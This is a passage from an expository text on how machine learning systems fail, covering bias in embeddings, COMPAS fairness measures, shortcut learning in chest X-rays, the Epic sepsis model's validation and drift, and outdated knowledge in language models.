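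One of the tests used names from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers almost 5,000 CVs that were identical except for the names. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with Black-sounding names. In the embedding, the same white-sounding names were closer to pleasant words (effect size 1.50). This doesn't prove that software using the embedding would reject the same people, but the embedding contained the information it would need to do so.

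Some of the associations the embedding had learned were accurate. The strength of its association between women and each of 50 occupations had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. This makes it hard to define what a developer should remove. The share of nurses who are women helps answer a question about the workforce, but it should not count against a man who applies to be a nurse. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued in an earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that prejudice differs from other learned associations only in its harmful consequences, so no algorithm could remove it without knowledge of the society. Language models have since replaced these embeddings in most products, and auditors have adapted the swapped-name test for the newer models.

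### Models that exaggerate an imbalance

A system may also be more skewed than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that describes what is happening in a picture and who is doing it. In the training pictures of cooking, 33% of the cooks were men. When the program described new pictures, it identified only 16% of the cooks as men.

A program trained for accuracy probably exaggerates the imbalance because it is right more often if it guesses the more common answer whenever a picture is unclear. Suppose it can tell whether the cook is a man or a woman in half of 100 pictures, and the rest are too blurred. If it answers "woman" for every blurred picture, it will be right about 84 times, and only 16 or 17 of its answers will be "man". If it answered "man" for a random third of the blurred pictures, its answers would match the true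 proportions much better, but it would be right only about 78 times.

Zhao and colleagues found that the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points across the activities they studied, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up at least 70% of the people. It grew in only 45.75% of the activities. In a second experiment, on recognising objects that appear with men or women, the skew grew for about two-thirds of the objects, with an average increase of 3.6 points.

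### A proxy in place of the real target

A system can learn bias from a proxy even if nobody has judged anyone unfairly. Health systems in the United States use commercial programs to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. In *Racial bias in health algorithms*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and white patients who had received the same risk score from one widely used program. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

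The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Suppose two people are equally ill, and one receives $10,000 of care in a year and the other $7,000. A program that predicts both figures exactly would get a perfect score when tested against real costs, but it would rank the second person as less in need.

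According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the disparity.

### Feedback from a system's own decisions

Once a system is in use, its decisions can change the records its developers rely on. If the CV screener rejects women, a new screener trained on recent recruits will learn from even fewer women.

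In a hypothetical city, two districts each have 100 crimes a year, but last year's records show 60 in the north and 40 in the south. A program sends patrols wherever the records show more crime, and police record half of the crimes where they patrol but only a fifth elsewhere. The next year's records will therefore show 50 crimes in the north and 20 in the south. The north's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 71%, though actual crime is still equal, so checking the program against the new records would make it seem right.

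Bolukbasi and colleagues describe how feedback could arise in web search. Someone searches for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and the directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. A search engine that uses a biased embedding might rank John's page above Mary's, because the embedding puts male names closer to computing terms. Women in the field would then be harder to find, and future web text might mention them less. This example is hypothetical, like the policing one. Feedback is harder to document than the other routes, because researchers would need to know what the records would have looked like without the system.

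### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

The most influential argument about biased software in this period was over COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. US courts use such scores in decisions about bail and parole, and in some states in sentencing. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

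In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the program of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and looked up who had been arrested for a new crime within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that someone would reoffend. The results for the two largest groups were:

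| Outcome and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica's case rested on error rates. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score, was 45% for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones. An overall accuracy measure would not have revealed this, because the program ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups.

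Northpointe answered that a higher score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Among those with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. This share is called the positive predictive value, and equal values across groups are called predictive parity. By that standard, COMPAS was roughly fair. It also approximately met a related standard used by other critics of ProPublica, calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

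Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that both sides' demands can't generally be met at once. The proof is an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk.

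The identity follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, 500 people reoffend and the program rates 350 of them high-risk. Because the PPV is 0.7, those 350 are 70% of everyone rated high-risk, so the program rates 500 people high-risk, including 150 who don't reoffend. The false positive rate is 150 out of 500 non-reoffenders, or 30%. In a second group of 1,000 with the same PPV and FNR but a base rate of 30%, the program rates 210 of the 300 reoffenders high-risk, along with 90 of the 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is 12.9%. The program is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, but a non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as one in the second.

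In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With predictive parity, some difference in error rates was therefore unavoidable, so finding one doesn't show that Northpointe designed the program badly or used race. Only a program that never wrongly rates anyone high-risk could have both predictive parity and equal error rates. Chouldechova reports that Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for average scores, without any cut-off between low and high risk.

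The difference can still cause harm. If a high-risk rating meant ten more days in jail, Black defendants who would not be arrested again would spend about two days longer there on average than white defendants who would not be. Chouldechova also found that the gap in false positive rates persisted among defendants with few earlier offences. Where a high rating leads to help instead of punishment, the same gap might benefit Black defendants.

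The identity also doesn't determine whether a developer should let the false negative rates, the false positive rates or the predictive values differ by race. Keeping the predictive value for Black defendants at the white figure of 59%, and lowering their false positive rate to match too, would raise their false negative rate to about 70%, so the program would miss most of those it was supposed to find. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using separate cut-offs, but two people with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race. Choosing between these options requires a judgment about which mistakes matter most.

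The identity also takes the base rates as given, but those rates count arrests, which are a proxy for crime. In 2015 US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and every measure calculated from them will be misleading. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset also included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

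### How well the early remedies worked

Removing race or sex from a system's inputs does not always remove bias. Race is not among COMPAS's 137 variables, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, but the tool's error rates still differed by race. This is what the identity implies, because leaving out race does not change the base rates. Amazon's edits had a related weakness, since a CV contains many other clues to a person's sex.

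Removing a protected attribute such as sex can even make a score less fair. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same rating overstated women's risk compared with men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Auditors also need these attributes. Buolamwini and Gebru could find the gap between groups only because they had a record of each person's sex and skin type.

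Rebalancing the training data better suits the first route, too few examples of a group. It could also reduce exaggeration, since a program trained on equal numbers of men and women cooking would no longer gain accuracy by answering "woman" for every blurred picture. But rebalancing deliberately introduces a label shift, so if most cooks in the pictures the program is given in use are women, it will get more of the blurred ones wrong.

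Zhao and colleagues adjusted the program's outputs without changing the training data. Their method compares the share of men predicted for each activity, across a whole batch of pictures, with the share in the training data. Where the two differ by more than 5 percentage points, it changes the scores slightly in favour of the under-predicted sex, and repeats this up to 100 times. On test pictures it cut the average exaggeration by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%. Even complete success would have raised it only to 33%, the share in the training data, because the method corrects only the imbalance that the program adds to the one already in the data.

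For the health-care program, the natural remedy was to address the cause of the bias directly by changing the target from cost to illness. The estimated rise from 17.7% to 46.5% suggests that the bias had a large effect. Changing the target works only where a better measure exists, such as the diagnoses and test results that hospitals have. The developers of COMPAS had no similar option because courts have no record of unsolved crimes.

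Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove bias from the embedding itself. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", calculated the difference within each pair, and found the main direction, g, that these differences share. For each word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they then subtracted the part of its vector w that lies along g:

w_new = w − (w · g)g,

and rescaled the result to its original length. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. By their own definition of direct bias, this removes it completely for those pairs.

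Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, objected that the definition was too narrow. After the correction, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The method changes one direction out of 300, and most words keep their old neighbours. To measure the remaining bias, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that refer to one sex by definition. They then used a program with no gender information to sort the corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original male and female groups for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

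In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words and used it to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the correction. A second method, which tries to confine gender to a single number in each vector during training, did no better. In the same experiment, the classifier was right 96.5% of the time.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described such indirect associations, including one between "receptionist" and "softball", but their method was much better at removing direct ones. The remaining dispute is about how much the indirect associations matter. Gonen and Goldberg tested the words with the strongest bias, where traces are easiest to find, and did not test a hiring program that used the corrected vectors. Their results show that such a program could still learn to prefer men by using the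 other words on a CV, which is what Amazon feared its tool would do. Auditors have to test a program's decisions to find out whether it does this.

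## High test scores and failures on new inputs, 2018 to 2022

By 2018 researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against the same few public test sets. Baidu's team had broken a contest's rules, but reusing test sets within the rules might also have inflated scores across the field. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding two of the most popular test sets from scratch.

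### Rebuilding two famous test sets

Recht and colleagues built new tests for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures. They took new pictures from the original sources, which were the photo site Flickr for ImageNet and a larger collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10. From Flickr, they used only pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They also copied the labeling process. For ImageNet, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The new tests had 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

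Every existing model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are the results for a strong and a weak model on each:

| Test and model | Original test | New test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
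| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

old error − new error = (old error − E_old) + (E_old − E_new) + (E_new − new error).

E_old is the error rate a model would have on an unlimited supply of pictures chosen in the same way as those in the old test, and E_new is the same for the new test. The first bracket measures how much better the model looks because the old test was reused, the second measures the effect of the difference between the two kinds of picture, and the third measures chance variation in the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point.

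Newer models lost less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against test reuse as the cause of the drop. Reuse should have hurt newer models more, because researchers had tuned them on the test for longer. The best ImageNet model led AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old test and 28.2 on the new one. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. The models' ranking hardly changed.

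The remaining possible explanation was the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues knew what share of workers had selected each picture, so they built three versions of the new ImageNet test. The version behind the results above matched the original test's mix of easily and less easily recognised pictures, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the second version, at least 70% of workers had selected every picture, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. The third used the pictures that workers had selected most often, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three versions contained correctly labeled Flickr photos of the same kinds of objects, but a detail of how people chose the photos changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

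This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because workers selected pictures in the matched version slightly more often than those in the original test (73% against 71%), so it should have been no harder. One possible reason for the mismatch is that only about ten workers judged each new picture, which gives a rough estimate of how recognisable it is. The experiment also doesn't rule out that reuse had lowered every model's true accuracy by the same amount, since that would not change the ranking of the models or the gaps between them.

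A cleaner check needs fresh test cases from exactly the same source as the old ones. Kaggle's contests provide them, because the organisers hold back some answers until the end. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in about a hundred contests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that the order of teams on the public leaderboards predicted their order on the hidden data very well, even though thousands of teams may enter a single contest.

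The attack that Blum and Hardt described is therefore possible but seems to have been rare. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons. Researchers may follow the Ladder's rule without knowing it, as Blum and Hardt had proposed, or the models people build may be too similar for anyone to find one that fits the test by luck. The evidence does not favour either explanation. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning on test data remains common, and that no earlier study had isolated its effect when every model in a comparison is tuned that way.

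### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new pictures to the old ones as closely as possible. Hospitals don't try to match each other's X-rays, which differ in ways unrelated to disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

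They measured performance by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either alone, where its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This was probably because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of all the positive X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative ones from NIH, so knowing the hospital made it much easier to predict pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

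A network could easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which of two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital from most other regions of an X-ray too.

They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUC to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

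The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained on a single hospital's X-rays showed no clear loss in Indiana, but the same kind of shortcut was available inside one hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8% in the emergency department).

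During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in a hurry collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly and could serve as a shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data collected this way. They used 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly copied from scientific articles and websites, and about 112,000 others from a single US hospital. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

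To see what the networks relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first patient and rose about a million-fold for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. They also tested other explanations for the poor results in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The results also didn't improve when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes concept shift an unlikely cause.

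Testing at a new hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both, a network that has learned to recognise men will seem to detect the disease at both. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. It could pass a test at any hospital and still be useless for patients whose collapsed lung doctors have not yet noticed.

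Better data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast in four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, a popular open collection assembled by computer scientists, but in none of the three assembled by medical professionals. One COVID-19 model performed about as well at new sites as at its own hospital, with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients there and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections, according to *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022). However, it found only about half of the cases at its chosen threshold. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a range of newer networks still did significantly worse on X-rays from other collections.

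### Equal scores, different behaviour

The networks in these X-ray studies learned shortcuts because shortcuts raised their scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem that can arise even when shortcuts don't raise scores. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different systems that score about equally well on held-out data.

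Suppose a system predicts a number from two inputs by calculating w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in the training data both inputs always equal the right answer. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give a perfect score, in training and on the held-out test. Now suppose that in use only x₁ still equals the right answer, and one case has x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 4. Weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer, 10, but equal weights give 7, and weights of 0 and 1 give 4. The CV screener could have the same problem if every applicant with the right skills also used the agency's two-column template. Two training runs might produce screeners that both score 90%, one relying on the skills and the other on the template.

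The system that training produces may depend on the random seed, a number that sets such things as a network's starting values. D'Amour and colleagues trained systems repeatedly, changing only the seed or similar choices, and got nearly identical test scores. They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Systems with nearly the same test scores gave different results in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A mismatch between the training data and real use can't fully explain these differences, because it should have harmed otherwise identically trained systems in the same way.

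Stress tests take several forms. *Gender Shades* compared error rates between groups of people. Developers can also change one detail that shouldn't affect the output, for example by swapping the markers on two X-rays, and check whether the output changes. Or they can replace the whole test set with one that differs in a known way. ImageNet-C adds damage such as noise or blur to ImageNet's pictures, and ObjectNet has new photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. Both are covariate shifts. WILDS collects shifts that occur in practice, such as wildlife cameras in new locations and tissue samples from other hospitals, and some of these also change how common each answer is.

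D'Amour and colleagues found that making a system rely on the right patterns doesn't have to lower its ordinary test score. But developers must know which patterns are right and write a stress test for each, because the ordinary score doesn't show when a system relies on the wrong ones.

### When better test scores do carry over

The ranking of ImageNet models survived the move to new pictures, even though equal scores can hide such differences. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that this was common. They plotted many models' accuracy on an ordinary test against their accuracy under a distribution shift, and the points lay close to a line. The pattern held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and photos from wildlife cameras, and across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

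Recht and colleagues had already sketched why a line might appear. Suppose each model has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty, and a model is more likely to be right the more its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of a right answer follows a standard bell curve too, the model's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

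where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Undoing Φ gives a quantity that rises in a straight line with skill on any test. Two tests of the same models must therefore lie on a line when plotted against each other on this scale.

If the new pictures are harder and this lowers the quantity by 0.35 for every model, a model with 80% accuracy on the old test will have 69% on the new one, and a model with 90% will have 82%. The better model loses less accuracy, as Recht and colleagues found. They offered this as one simple way to get such a line and did not claim it was the true explanation.

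Accuracy on the line and underspecification are compatible. A line through models whose scores run from 56% to 83% shows that large improvements carry over to new inputs. It doesn't help a buyer choose between two systems that both score 90%, the situation D'Amour and colleagues studied. A developer also can't use the line to predict how far accuracy will fall without first testing some models on the new kind of input.

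Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 pictures and for the tissue samples in WILDS. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can even reverse when training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using the irrelevant features, which may vary much more in a new setting. In Zech and colleagues' experiment with unequal pneumonia rates, a higher score on the usual test also went with a lower one elsewhere.

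Some models did better on changed inputs than their standard test scores would predict. The best-known was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned to match pictures with captions from a huge and varied collection from the web, and could then classify ImageNet's pictures without training on ImageNet's labeled examples. It lost far less accuracy on sketches, unusual photographs and other changed inputs than ordinary models with the same ImageNet score.

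Researchers disagreed about why CLIP was more robust than earlier models. It differed from them in the amount and variety of its data, its use of captions and its training method, and any of these could have made the difference. Later experiments that varied these factors separately pointed mainly to the variety of the pictures. A sceptic could reply that such a broad collection probably already included sketches and odd photographs, so the shifted tests contained little that was new to CLIP. Either view gives developers a similar reason to train on data that cover the situations the system will meet. The disagreement matters for inputs that are rare even on the web, such as X-rays from a particular scanner.

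### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals across the United States were meanwhile using a sepsis prediction model that few outsiders had tested. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment is important. The model came from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of US hospitals use, and it calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

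In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They studied 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. Epic's documents and earlier studies had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

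The hospital set its alert threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 843 of these stays, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, though doctors gave 60% of those patients antibiotics in time anyway. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, which is 7% of all sepsis cases and one for every 38 stays with an alert. If staff had rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, they would have needed 109 checks to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

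Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and dated its onset. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after the onset of sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

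Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold was low, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and it would not change the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying that customers could see the full formula. It pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina in which use of the model was associated with 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. An association like this can have other causes. It also doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because the Michigan team had not measured deaths.

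Later research supported the idea that the model was partly copying doctors, much like a network that looks for chest tubes. It was least accurate when doctors needed help, before they suspected a serious infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another Michigan team's study of 77,000 hospitalised adults. Using predictions from the whole stay, the team found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% when the team used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than a coin toss, when they used only predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infections.

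The original model's results also varied from place to place, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be adjusted to each hospital's records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

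Some of the old problems remain. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's setting could get very different results. The test also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because they began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when the model is unreliable. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

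### Watching for drift after launch

The results of a good local test before launch can go out of date. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news organisation STAT, which found that the predictive value of Epic's original model had dropped significantly over time. Such gradual change is called drift, and hospitals can look for it in the system's inputs, its outputs and its accuracy on recent cases.

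Inputs and outputs are the easiest to monitor, because they are available immediately. The developer records what is normal, such as the average age of patients or the share who trigger an alert, and sets a limit beyond which someone investigates. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows how this could have worked when COVID-19 arrived. In the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, Epic's model raised alerts for 8.5% to 9.6% of patients a day. The share was still 9.4% in the week of the first case, then rose to 10.6%, 15.2% and 20.5% over the next three weeks, so it would have passed a 10% limit within a fortnight. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

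A monitor like this can't show whether the system has become less accurate. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the extra alerts may have been appropriate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Even if the alerts were correct, staff had to deal with 43% more of them per day during an emergency, although there were 35% fewer patients. Such a monitor can also miss a concept shift entirely.

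Measuring accuracy directly requires the correct answers, which may take a long time to arrive. A bank may have to wait five years to learn whether a five-year loan is repaid, and by then its applicants may have changed again. Comparing several models with each other is a partial substitute. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' accuracy on shifted inputs is linearly related to their accuracy on the original test, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows a similar line. Developers can measure agreement without correct answers, so they can use it to estimate accuracy on new inputs. However, the estimate depends on that linear relationship, and models that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on wrong answers.

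A sepsis alert can also affect the data used to judge its accuracy. It may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the clinical definition of sepsis that researchers use to decide whether the alert was right. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's new version, though sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change noticeably after its launch. They add that there is no standard solution. Switching the alerts off for some patients would give cleaner data, but the hospitals relied on them for care.

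For some decisions, such as the CV screener's rejections, the company never learns whether the decision was right. It could find out only by occasionally interviewing people with low scores and accepting that some of those interviews would be wasted.

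## Language models with fixed knowledge, 2021 to 2024

Language models go out of date even if people keep asking them the same questions. When a new president takes office, the right answer to "Who is the president?" changes. This kind of change is called concept shift. Starting in 2021, several teams measured how quickly it makes models less accurate and tested ways to fix the problem.

### Why a model's knowledge goes stale

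A language model stores facts in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a separate list. It learns facts because they help it predict text. For example, a model trained on enough text about France will give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". The weights stop changing when training ends, so the model's answers don't reflect facts that change later.

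A language model's weights do not indicate the present date. Models are usually trained without the date of each text. One article may describe the basketball player LeBron James as a Cavaliers player and another as a Lakers player, with nothing to show which is newer. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) calls the result averaging, because the model may have low confidence in every answer that was correct at some time.

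Older facts also have an advantage because text about them has had more time to accumulate. Suppose one person ran a company from 2015 to 2021, a successor took over in January 2022, and the training data end that December. If the web gains 1,000 sentences a year that name the company's head, the training data contain 7,000 with the old name and 1,000 with the new one. A model that matched these frequencies would give the old name a probability of 87.5%. Models can also do badly on facts from the distant past, because the web has less text from those years. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models did badly both on detailed questions about the past and on fairly new information.

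Putting a date in the question does not always help. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

### Errors on text from after the training period

As with the CV screener, a held-out test from the same years as the training data does not reveal this problem. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much such a test overstates performance. They trained two copies of the same model on equal amounts of text. The text for one copy ended in September 2017, while the text for the other included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both copies on 24,000 new documents from those two years.

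The measure was perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it)),

where N is the number of words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely words.

On a large collection of news, perplexity was 18.4 for the up-to-date model and 21.3 for the outdated one, which is 16% worse. The outdated model was 6% worse on a second news collection and 8% worse on summaries of scientific papers. These percentages depend partly on how much recent text the up-to-date model was trained on. Text from the test years made up 35% of that model's training data in the first collection and 6% in the second. In all three collections, the outdated model's disadvantage grew as the test months got later.

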